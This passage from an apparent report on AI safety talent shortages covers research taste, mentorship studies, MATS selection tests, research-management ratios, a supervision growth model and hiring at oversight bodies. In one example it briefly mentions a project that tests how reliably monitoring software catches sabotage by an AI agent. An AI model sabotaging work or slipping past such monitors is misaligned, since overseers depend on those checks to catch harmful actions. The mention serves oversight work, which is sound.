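But selection could explain much of the two- to fourfold gap. The researchers matched students on recorded characteristics, but a mentor may notice promise that no record contains. A student who picks an excellent mentor before prize committees have noticed that mentor may already have good taste. Well-known mentors can also help students get nominated for prizes and academy places. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, a 2026 paper on the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, reports that the models in this research explain only 34% to 44% of the variation in students' success. Good mentors probably make a difference, but a smaller one than the gap suggests.

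In *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) studied how scientists become senior authors, the people who lead the research behind a paper. They found that a scientist seldom appears as senior author in a top multidisciplinary journal without having published there before. They call senior authors "chaperoned" if they had previously published in the journal only as junior authors. In high-impact journals, papers by chaperoned senior authors had more impact on average than papers by senior authors new to the journal.

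This is weaker evidence about taste. A junior author may learn what a particular journal's editors like, which is useful but has little to do with choosing good questions. People from rich, well-connected laboratories are also likely to publish in the same journals at both stages of their careers. Sekara and colleagues found a stronger effect in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences, so it may be weaker in AI research too.

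Later mentors may matter more than early ones. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdoctoral researchers. Their postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than their graduate mentors did. This finding is mildly encouraging for fellowships that take people after a degree. However, it may partly reflect selection, because mentors at that stage can see what applicants have already done and the best mentors can choose more accurately.

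*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) measures scientists' success by how many doctoral students they later supervised. This is the most relevant measure here because AI safety is short of people who can supervise others. Among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, those with several supervisors did better on this measure than those with one. Having supervisors with very different expertise raised both the chance of later supervising many students and the chance of supervising none. Adding a second mentor to a fellowship is fairly cheap, and would also reduce the risk that a fellow copies one person's blind spots.

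### Attempts to measure it

If employers could test for taste, they would not have to wait years to find out who has it. Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 took a research-taste test. The results appear in *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, one of a set of unsigned analyses on a website that names no publisher. The analyses probably come from MATS or someone working with it, since they draw on applicants' records and recommend changes for the next cohort.

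The analysis checked whether applicants who scored higher on the taste test were more likely to appear on at least one mentor group's list of people it wanted. When a random applicant who made a list was compared with a random applicant who did not, the first had the higher score about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. A coding test did about as well, at 61%. Adding part of the taste test to the overall score MATS already used improved the predictions by an amount barely distinguishable from zero. Applicants who cheated on the taste test scored high, but mentors rarely wanted them.

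At best, then, the test picks up a little of what mentors look for. It may not measure taste, because mentors choosing applicants for their lists are only predicting how those applicants will do. To validate such a test, somebody would have to follow high and low scorers for years and see who chose better projects.

Mentors who rate fellows after a fellowship have the advantage of having watched them work. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from the same website, examined ratings of 76 to 106 fellows in each of four earlier cohorts. Mentors had scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the scores. The figure would be about 25% if the four scores were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. The result implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5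 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

The analysis attributes this largely to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. Halo effects are common in ratings of people, but able fellows may also be good at several things. Taste was not among the four qualities, so these ratings can't show whether mentors are able to judge it separately. Employers have suggested to MATS Research that each mentor provide a standard reference assessing taste, speed, communication and independence. The ratings give some reason for caution about this idea, because if the scores mostly move together, a separate mark for taste will add little to the mentor's overall recommendation. It might be more informative to have fellows predict the results of their experiments in writing, and to count how often they are right.

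### What automation does to the value of taste

MATS Research's interviewees expected AI to make taste more valuable and junior technical work less so. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents could now build whole software features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools because they noticed when the AI's code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted such code, which then had to be rewritten. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years.

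These were forecasts, and the interviewees still mainly wanted Iterators when they made them. John Teichman, who did the interviews, later wrote that the companies were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". The evidence about junior engineers is more concrete, but it concerns judgement about code, and someone who is good at spotting badly designed software may not know which risk to study.

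If AI agents did steps A and B ten times as fast, starting with the wrong one would delay the team by about ten days on average, instead of more than three months. But the team would also make ten times as many choices, so one that always started with A would still complete more than twice as many projects as one that always started with B. Taste would lose its value only if computing became so cheap that a team could try nearly everything, and even then somebody would have to decide which results to believe.

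AI agents could make it easier or harder for junior researchers to develop judgement. Many now learn by running other people's experiments and seeing the results, and agents may take over much of that work. But if agents could finish a three-month project in about a week, a fellow could choose and test ten projects during a fellowship instead of one. Fellows would benefit only if they chose the projects themselves and took the time to understand why some failed.

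### Whether AI systems can choose research directions

The forecast that people with research taste will be in demand assumes that AI systems won't acquire it too. METR's finding about faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show whether they will, because it concerned well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what needs doing.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models choose research ideas. They gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In the literature they cited, the proposals resembled the human papers about 26% as much as the human papers resembled one another. For their ideas, the figure was 18%. Giving the models more information about the field, or having them write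 many more proposals, did not close the gap.

Resemblance to other people's papers is a doubtful measure of taste, since an original idea would score badly. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the six models by expert rating, matched the most human ideas. The study's more useful evidence comes from eleven experienced reviewers, who scored 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was only four points for presentation but 20 for expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart had the lowest expected success, which suggests most were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

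The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human papers came from projects that had worked well enough to publish, whereas nobody had filtered out the AI ideas that would fail. The reviewers also guessed correctly that most of the proposals came from AI, which may have affected their marks. None of the six models was among the strongest available. The one the reviewers rated highest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came within three points of the human papers overall and beat them on soundness and contribution, but scored lower on feasibility and expected success. Stronger models may well have closed more of the gap.

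Zhong and colleagues found that models came up with the same problems as human researchers much more often than the same approaches. Human researchers also agree more on problems than on approaches, but even after allowing for this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further short on approaches. Llama 4 Scout fell short by about the same proportion on both. The finding doesn't quite fit the picture of AI doing the work while people set the direction. If the pattern holds for better models, the scarce human skill will be less naming important problems than knowing which plan for solving them is likely to work. The sabotage team needed this skill to see that step A had only a 30% chance.

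Models do better when they only have to judge. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. Training a fairly small model on such pairs raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6%. The trained model did just as well on papers published after its training period, so it had not simply memorised which papers were famous.

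Citations give AI developers plenty of quick, imperfect feedback, as a mentor's ratings do for Olah's students. This may matter because slow feedback is probably a problem for machines too. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that models have improved steadily at proving theorems and writing code but have lagged at long-term research taste. A proof or a program is much quicker to check than a research direction. But citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, and an oversight organisation often has to ask questions that few others are working on. A model trained to predict citations could steer the organisation towards topics that are already popular.

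*Taste: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a test closer to the work of an oversight organisation. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI models are still worse than experts at comparing research ideas. Experts can also misjudge proposals, so the strongest test would be to carry out those on which models and experts disagree.

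## Managing researchers and the limit it sets on growth

An organisation whose leaders choose excellent research questions can still get little done if nobody has time to read the researchers' results or notice when two researchers are solving the same problem. Every new researcher needs this supervision, so the number of people who can provide it limits how fast an organisation can grow.

### What managing researchers involves

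Suppose a junior researcher takes on the project from the previous section, testing how reliably monitoring software catches sabotage by an AI agent. The manager starts by explaining what a finished result looks like, when it is due, and which decisions the researcher can make alone. Without this guidance, the researcher might spend three months on a polished tool when the team needed a rough figure in three weeks.

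Then somebody has to review the work. If the monitoring software caught 95% of the agent's sabotage attempts, the reviewer should read some of them to find out whether the monitoring was good or the sabotage was clumsy. An oversight organisation needs careful review more than most, because a mistake may end up in a published judgement about a company.

Managers also decide which project takes priority, typically when two need the same engineer or computers. They help researchers improve their skills too, which often conflicts with getting results quickly. Redesigning a researcher's flawed experiment gets a better result this month, but researchers who have to find the flaw themselves may not need help with the next experiment.

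Hiring takes a lot of time. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised for a manager for the group that studies the inner workings of its models. The advert, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, mentions predicting how many people the team will need, designing interviews, assessing candidates and persuading the best to accept.

Dismissing people is the part of the job many managers would most like to avoid. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that he hated giving negative performance reviews and letting people go, and that there were sometimes tears. He thinks a manager has to be empathetic but put the organisation's needs first. Putting off a dismissal hurts a small team, because a struggling researcher usually takes up more of a supervisor's time than a successful one.

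### Research leads, people managers and research managers

One person can do all of this for a few researchers, but larger teams often divide it. A research lead decides which questions to ask and judges whether an experiment is sound and what it shows. A people manager looks after employees' careers and performance, and usually runs hiring. A research manager keeps projects and researchers on track without necessarily setting the research agenda. Job titles don't reliably follow these distinctions. Anthropic has used "Research Manager" for a job that is largely people management, while MATS's research managers look after fellows who are not their employees.

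Anthropic wrote in the 2024 advert that its interpretability teams needed leadership in research, engineering, project management and people management, and that it believed no one could sustainably lead a larger team in all four. It therefore preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager, who by default took charge of people and projects, though it had seen other arrangements succeed. Google DeepMind had also separated people managers from research leads by then.

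Pairing a research lead with a manager costs two senior salaries, and the two may disagree. The lead may want another month to understand a strange result when the manager has promised a report by Friday. Somebody needs the final say, and in an oversight organisation it should probably be the lead if the question is whether the evidence is good enough to publish.

At MATS the mentor acts as research lead. In *About my Job*, a research manager at its London office describes their own share of the work in 2025. The manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress and well-being, look for weaknesses in planned experiments and decide what to ask the mentor. Follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and sorting out access to computers, took about an hour per fellow. This varied, and some fellows needed little more than a short weekly check-in.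 The manager could also summarise progress for the mentor, so that the mentor's time with the fellow went mostly on research.

Managing research overlaps with supervising it. MATS's job advert, *Research Manager*, lists giving feedback on papers as a possible part of the role. MATS's managers have compared their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. The London manager gave six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching, and reported that colleagues had divided theirs very differently.

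### How many researchers one manager can support

How many people one manager can supervise depends on what the manager is responsible for. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 20 MATS mentors supervised 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, about three each. At GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, one research manager supports 10 to 15 fellows per cohort and meets each of them weekly, according to the job advert *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. At the London manager's rate of an hour and a half per fellow, 12 fellows would take 18 hours a week, which is feasible. A mentor who also had to check code and data for 12 people would have little time for anything else.

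For permanent teams, a co-author of MATS's 2024 report on what employers wanted suggested a figure between these two estimates. One manager makes room for 5 to 10 more researchers of the Iterator type, who run experiments within an existing agenda. On this view, the manager is responsible for about half the team's output, and so is worth two and a half to five researchers. This was a rule of thumb from an online discussion, and it assumed that the organisation could find those researchers once it had the manager. The organisation also needs the money to pay them. If either is missing, an extra manager is worth much less.

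The people MATS interviewed gave similar proportions. For every 50 new Iterators, many wanted about ten Amplifiers to manage them, or one for every five, and one or two Connectors to create new research agendas. One or two Connectors could not review the experiments of 50 people in any detail, so the plan works only if some of the Iterators are experienced enough to check their colleagues' work and design the next experiment themselves.

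These ratios help explain why organisations need managers once they reach a certain size. MATS found in 2024 that organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom had a strong need for Amplifiers, because they were usually short of money and the founders could manage people themselves. As organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need people who could manage staff, projects and research. Even at the most generous ratio, of ten people to one manager, a team of 20 needs at least two managers, so one founder can no longer support everyone directly.

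METR and Apollo Research, with 25 and 27 technical staff, are both past this size, and each would need roughly three to five managers. The British institute, with over 100, would need at least ten, plus someone to manage them. On Into AI Safety, Kidd said Amplifiers were the dominant hiring need at organisations of 10 to 30 people, and that the larger companies wanted them almost as much as Iterators. He counts himself as an Amplifier and was arguing that the field neglects them, but his claim about medium-sized organisations matches what employers told MATS.

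AI may further increase the demand for managers. In January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, another interview with Kidd, described demand as starting to move away from Iterators as organisations grew and coding agents made the engineering easier. If each junior researcher can run three times as many experiments, there are three times as many results to check. A research lead might then be able to support fewer people, unless AI systems also do much of the checking.

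### Anthropic's search for managers

In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire, and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. The role had been hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team had 17 of the perhaps 50 people worldwide who worked full-time on this kind of research, and ten of the 17 had joined in 2023. At five to ten researchers per manager, a team that had more than doubled in about a year could easily have outgrown its managers.

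The MATS co-author predicted that Anthropic would relax the job's requirements if the problem became severe. The technical requirements were already fairly light at the time. The company asked for at least two years of management experience and treated a year of technical experience as a bonus. Anthropic's *Research Manager* (2025) shows that the company was still advertising the post in June 2025.

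By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), the team no longer had open posts for managers, though it was actively hiring researchers and engineers. Anthropic had also raised its technical requirements for managers, and now looked for a background in machine learning or a related field and a record of leading highly technical teams.

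So the shortage probably eased, at least in this team. Anthropic may have hired enough managers or promoted some of its researchers, and a company that can raise its requirements is unlikely to be struggling to find managers. But the job offered $350,000 to $500,000, which few nonprofits can pay. Anthropic's success in finding managers may even have made it harder for oversight organisations to find theirs.

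### A simple model of supervision

Hiring managers from other fields can relieve an organisation fairly quickly. Producing senior researchers, who can judge content and supervise others, takes much longer, because each of them first needs supervision. A simple formula shows how this limits growth:

New senior researchers per year = S × k × p / T

Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise four juniors, and a quarter of those juniors become senior after five years. That adds 100 senior researchers, an average of 20 a year. If the new seniors then supervise juniors at the same rate, and the same share become senior, the number of seniors doubles every five years, which is growth of about 15% a year. This assumes that no senior researchers leave. If ten a year left for other work, the initial gain would fall by half.

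These numbers are illustrative. For AI safety, p and T are particularly hard to estimate because structured training is only about five years old.

Raising S to 150 would increase the gain from 20 to 30 a year. Raising k to 6 would have the same effect if nothing else changed. Raising p to 0.5 would double the gain from 20 to 40, and cutting T to four years would increase it to 25.

The quickest way to raise S is to recruit experienced researchers from other fields. Once they had learned enough about AI safety to supervise, twenty recruits would equal the number the field itself produces in a year. An organisation can raise p by selecting juniors better or by giving promising ones a reason to stay. It can reduce T by giving them responsibility earlier, but promoting people before they can judge research only increases the number of people with senior titles.

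The temptation is to raise k, since a senior researcher can agree to take on more juniors overnight. But each junior then gets less attention, and fewer may learn to work independently. Suppose each extra junior lowers p by five percentage points, with the other numbers as before:

| Juniors per senior | Juniors in training | Share who become senior | New seniors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 35% | 14 |
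| 3 | 300 | 30% | 18 |
| 4 | 400 | 25% | 20 |
| 5 | 500 | 20% | 20 |
| 6 | 600 | 15% | 18 |
| 8 | 800 | 5% | 8 |

With eight juniors per senior instead of four, the field has twice as many juniors but produces fewer than half as many seniors. In reality, the share of juniors who become seniors might fall less steeply than this, or more steeply. Doubling the number of juniors per senior from four to eight is worthwhile only if that share stays above 12.5% and the training takes no longer.

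Spreading supervision too thin is easy to miss because the number of staff and papers rises at once, while the lack of new senior researchers becomes obvious only years later. Some organisations might reasonably accept this trade-off. A leader who thinks the next two years will decide whether AI development goes well may prefer 800 juniors running experiments now to a larger supply of supervisors in 2031. But those juniors would also get less help in avoiding bad experiments.

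Research managers can raise k with less damage. If a senior researcher spends 20 hours a week supervising four juniors, each junior gets five hours. If a research manager handled an hour and a half of each junior's five hours, the senior could supervise nearly six juniors in the same time. At the original p of 0.25, the field would gain almost 29 seniors a year instead of 20. It would need around 40 to 60 research managers, each working with 10 to 15 juniors. This calculation is optimistic, because some of a research manager's work is extra help that the senior would never have given. But these managers don't all need to spend five years learning to do AI safety research first.

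### Comparing the model with MATS's growth figures

In November 2025 Kidd reported that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications to be a fellow by a factor of 1.8, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He took the gap as a sign that the field mainly lacked training programmes and founders. He pointed out that he runs a training programme himself, and warned that he had less evidence for this argument than he would have liked.

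If these rates lasted three years, mentor applications would grow more than tenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, while the number of researchers would about double. The number of researchers added each year would grow by 25% a year and fellow applications by 80%, so the number added per fellow application would fall by about 30% a year.

The model predicts this kind of gap because the number of applicants isn't in the formula. Once seniors have as many juniors as they can supervise, more applicants help only by allowing better selection, which may raise p. But the gap could also arise because organisations lack money for new posts or because the extra applicants are weaker. The same people may also apply to several programmes, and AI has made applications much easier to write. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, and many of those applicants would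 probably struggle in a research job however much supervision they had.

The figure of 1.25 is harder to compare with the model because it covers junior researchers as well as senior ones. If the number of seniors grew at the same rate, it would triple in five years. To achieve that through training alone, each senior would have to produce two new seniors in that time instead of one, for example if half the juniors succeeded instead of a quarter. Recruiting seniors from universities and AI companies would have the same effect. So either the illustrative numbers are too pessimistic, or outsiders provide many of the seniors, or the number of juniors is growing faster than the number of people able to supervise them. Kidd's figures don't show which explanation is right.

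### Are supervisors scarce if so many people want to mentor?

Mentor applications are growing faster than fellow applications, which is odd if the field lacks supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Kidd told Into AI Safety that 275 people applied to mentor the following summer, and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He thought at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the rejected applicants were good enough. Yet in the same interview he called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

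Much of the growth in mentor applications must come from existing researchers who have only recently heard of MATS or decided to apply. It can't mainly reflect growth in the number of senior researchers, because another year at the same rate would mean about 600 applications, as many as there were full-time technical researchers in the September 2025 count. Researchers have good reason to apply, since MATS supports the fellows financially and mentors get research help at little cost.

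Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee. A 12-week fellowship lasts less than a twentieth of the five years in the model. A researcher may be willing to advise three fellows for a summer but not have time to supervise three permanent staff. Kidd's two statements are compatible if he meant that the field is short of people who can lead teams for years, the shortage that matters most to an oversight organisation.

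For fellowships themselves, however, his figures are evidence against a shortage of mentors. The 100 to 150 good mentor applicants whom MATS rejected could have supervised 300 to 450 fellows, at three each. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) gives MATS's whole intake as about 300 fellows a year, and lists funding, office space, housing and research management capacity as constraints. At GovAI's ratio, supporting the extra fellows would take another 20 to 45 research managers. Kidd passes the names of good rejected mentors to other programmes, so some of them find fellows elsewhere. But MATS could probably expand faster with more money and research managers than with more people offering to mentor.

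### Does a good research manager have to be a good researcher?

The London manager in *About my Job* studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services before joining MATS. The manager found that it wasn't always necessary to understand a fellow's work deeply, because questions about priorities, collaborators and doubts could help even when they discussed the project only in the abstract. The manager later left MATS to continue managing research at the British institute.

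Requiring managers to be excellent researchers may also produce worse managers. Several people at growing organisations told MATS in 2024 that strong research vision and taste seemed to go with less willingness to compromise. When hiring Amplifiers, they put collaborative skills first because their existing leaders could supply the vision. This was only an impression from a few interviews. Still, handling leave requests and interview schedules takes first-rate researchers away from judging research, which few people in the field can do.

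A manager also has to know when to disagree. The London manager found this hard and thought that being too deferential let fellows down. Too much support and too little criticism early in a project could lead a fellow to run experiments that showed nothing useful. A manager needs some knowledge of the field to recognise when a researcher gives a bad answer about what an experiment will show.

Performance reviews raise the same difficulty. A researcher with no results after six months may have had bad luck with a good question or persisted with a bad one. A manager who can't tell which has to ask the research lead, who may have chosen the question. Dismissing someone unfairly and keeping someone who should be dismissed are both serious mistakes in a team of ten.

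Kidd's view is somewhere in between. He compares Amplifiers to the technical programme managers of the software industry, who may write little code but would struggle if they couldn't code at all. He told Into AI Safety that most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience, and that their previous jobs include AI safety research, data science and, for a few, product management. He thinks people can learn operations by joining a well-run team, but technical skills are harder to learn on the job. This may be why an ample supply of operations staff doesn't solve the problem. MATS recently hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, but people in those jobs typically have less research or engineering experience than an Amplifier needs.

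How much research ability a manager needs depends largely on who else is available. A manager who has to judge the work alone needs to be a good researcher, but one paired with a strong research lead needs only to follow the team's arguments and notice evasive answers, which a capable person from another technical field can learn to do. Small oversight organisations often can't afford to hire both, so they look for one person with both sets of skills, and few such people exist. A good manager who is not a researcher can help a senior researcher supervise six juniors instead of four, but can't help an organisation that has no senior researcher.

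## The evidence for a shortage and its possible causes

Most of the evidence that AI safety is short of experienced leaders comes from asking people in the field what they need. They may well be right, but employers in most fields complain that good people are hard to find, and most of the questions came from organisations that run training programmes. Figures on how long senior posts stay empty, or how often good candidates turn them down, would be more convincing, but few organisations publish them.

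### What employers told MATS

MATS began its 2024 interviews because people in AI safety often claimed that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding the field back. Its staff interviewed 31 people anonymously, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. Early on, they found the claim only partly true. It applied mainly to medium-sized organisations whose leaders had too little time, and even there skill with people often mattered more than deep ideas about AI. Small organisations usually got plenty of ideas from their founders. One interviewee complained that the field had a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

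In 2024, employers mostly lacked people to run experiments (Iterators) and people to run teams (Amplifiers). AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, while growing organisations mainly wanted Amplifiers. Few employers were looking for Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. MATS also saw too few Amplifiers coming from other fields or technical jobs to meet demand.

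One reader of the MATS report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for measuring a shortage of leaders, because an organisation that already has a head will not report needing one, and nobody can interview an oversight organisation that doesn't exist yet. A co-author replied that MATS had deliberately avoided saying much about founders. The report also left out governance organisations because MATS had too little data on them.

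After 23 interviews for MATS Research in late 2025, John Teichman concluded that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire. They couldn't spare the time to train anyone, so they looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them, so finding more supervisors would not have helped.

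Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions, and it doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view. That number would matter with a sample this small. If MATS had picked the 23 at random and 15 of them had complained of too few supervisors, the share of all employers with the same complaint could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. But MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviewees worked in governance. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not expressly checked, so the change of emphasis between the two reports could reflect a change in the field or just a different set of interviewees.

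MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it trains researchers and the 2025 report ended by asking for donations. But the finding is slightly awkward for MATS, which makes it a little easier to believe. MATS mostly trains juniors, and a field with too few supervisors has less use for another few hundred of them.

### Fellows, generalists and jobs

In April 2026 the organisers of the Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists, argued that the most severe shortage was of people who don't do research. They expected the 20 or so research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programmes for other kinds of work to train around 300.

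The imbalance in these figures is similar to that in the field itself, which the same organisers thought had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. If there were 3,000 researchers and 300 others, the research fellowships were training about three people for every four existing researchers, while the non-research programmes were training one for every person already in a non-research role. By this measure, generalists were if anything slightly better supplied.

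The organisers' hiring experience is better evidence. They reported that research vacancies often drew dozens of qualified applicants, whereas non-research vacancies often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five met the core requirements. They found founders and senior operations staff among the hardest people to hire. They had talked to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months, but they were recruiting for a programme that depended on the shortage being real.

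The figure of none to five also depends on the definition of "qualified", whose core requirements were general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Somebody who had run a hospital laboratory for ten years might easily be competent enough but not know enough about AI safety. The figure therefore reflects how few competent people already know the field. That is a real problem for an employer who needs someone next month, but less of a problem for one who can wait half a year.

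The organisers' claim that research vacancies attract plenty of good applicants seems to contradict Teichman's finding, but most of those vacancies were probably for junior or mid-level researchers, whom the fellowships supply in large numbers. The 2025 count put the technical workforce at about 600, growing by 21% a year, or about 125 new jobs. Even a workforce of 3,000 would add only about 630 jobs a year at that rate, fewer than one for every three research fellows. Competition is probably less fierce than this, because some fellows attend two programmes and some jobs open up when people leave, but it is still hard to argue that the field lacks beginners.

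### What the May 2026 review found

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is the most useful check on these claims. It draws on every post and document about AI safety hiring that its author could find from a period of about three years, and on five interviews with senior operations staff. It concludes that the field lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, and that research managers seemed particularly hard to find. For senior operations jobs, employers wanted people who were both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly found junior people who were committed and senior people who were not.

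She found no systematic data on whether leaders and founders are in short supply. She guessed that the field needs more leaders, because experienced people of most kinds are scarce and she had heard of a few organisations that had struggled for a long time to hire a head. She estimated that new AI safety organisations number in the low tens each year, and knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders. There might even be enough founders but too little support for them. The closest thing to quantitative evidence was a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that helped to popularise AI safety. Respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but the question covered all the movement's causes.

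The review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside its section on grantmakers, as its author warned. She had been in the field for only four months, and Kidd commented on her draft. The review's agreement with the MATS reports that senior researchers are scarce is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Her failure to find data on leaders is more informative, because she had looked hard and was inclined to believe in the shortage.

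She also explained why a shortage of leaders might not show up in vacancy figures. If a head leaves and nobody suitable applies, one of the researchers may take over out of duty. The post is then filled, but by a reluctant manager, and the organisation has one fewer researcher.

### Vacancies and turnover at the top

The American centre has the most visible vacancy. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, stood in for him (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026).

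The government had found people to take the job, so this does not prove that nobody qualified wants such jobs. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Donald Trump's first term. His predecessor, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April, reportedly because he used to work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, attributes this explanation to sources of *The Washington Post*. If they were right, the centre lost a director for political reasons. The job may since have become less attractive, because the centre's staff now report to the White House, a change that ABC News said had raised concerns about their independence.

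American agencies also leave top posts empty in fields with far more candidates. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated one in November 2026. The length of the vacancy at the American centre is therefore very weak evidence about the supply of AI researchers.

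The European case is no more helpful. The Commission chose one of its own long-serving officials as the first head of the EU AI Office, so the appointment doesn't show how hard it would have been to hire someone from outside.

Turnover at the British institute, AISI, is more suggestive. Its director has been in the job for a year and its chief technology officer for two and a half, but its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and one of its research directors, Yarin Gal, have left. This fits the idea that people who can judge research are harder to keep than people who manage and advise. Two departures could easily be a coincidence, though, and researchers of their standing have attractive alternatives in any field.

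The best evidence of a hard-to-fill post comes from Anthropic, which isn't an oversight organisation. Its interpretability team called the research manager role hard to fill, and 14 months later, in June 2025, the company was still advertising for one. It may have hired one manager in between and then looked for another.

### Pay at AI companies

Anthropic offered research managers $350,000 to $500,000 in 2026. At those salaries, the American centre's entire budget of $10 million a year would pay for 20 to 28 people, with nothing left for computers or other staff. Company staff may also own shares. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold none of its shares, so a senior researcher who left the company to evaluate it would probably have to give up their shares as well as their salary.

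High pay elsewhere doesn't fully explain the shortage, though, because the companies offering it were also short of people in 2024. Their safety teams told MATS they had a large backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it, and Anthropic couldn't find managers. Pay probably affects where experienced people work more than how many there are. That still matters a great deal to oversight organisations, which may be the last to benefit when supply improves.

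Nonprofits could in principle pay more, since donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people decide on such grants, and they are too busy to pursue every promising opportunity. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half the money, and it doesn't fund some whole categories of project. An oversight organisation that wants to double its senior salaries may therefore have only one or two funders to ask. The reviewer expected a stock market listing by Anthropic to bring the field far more money than it could sensibly manage. The listing would also make Anthropic's shares easier to sell, and so more attractive as pay.

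### Moving between companies and oversight bodies

Many people, including METR's founder, have moved from AI companies into oversight. These companies are where many researchers learn how the most advanced models work, so an oversight body that refused to hire from them would have far fewer candidates for its top posts. Oversight bodies also lose researchers to the companies, but some of them may later return knowing more.

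Moving between employers reduces the supply of researchers when a past job disqualifies them from oversight work. Burns is an extreme example if the reports are accurate, because he lost a post dealing with all the AI companies after having worked at one of them. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules, which METR's critics want for good reasons, would have a similar but milder effect. A year's wait before anyone could examine a former employer might be reasonable in a large profession, but in this one it could exclude a large share of the experienced evaluators.

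Turnover also takes up time, because each new research director has to learn the team's work and win the trust of its staff and of the companies it tests. If that takes six months, an organisation whose directors stay for two years spends a quarter of its time with a director who is still learning, compared with a tenth if they stay for five. Each organisation could therefore get less out of the qualified people in the field, even if their number stayed the same.

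### Civil service rules

Hiring is even harder for government bodies. British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. An ordinary civil service competition could hardly move that quickly, especially for posts that also require security vetting.

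The Commission, which regulates these appointments, may make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI approached it in 2024. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that the work was urgent and that nobody in government had the necessary skills. They then piloted "Class Approvals", in which the Commission set conditions for a type of role instead of judging each case. The conditions also covered how AISI would choose people, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could hire a small number of people within those limits and had to report regularly. Once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised the department's allowance of exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

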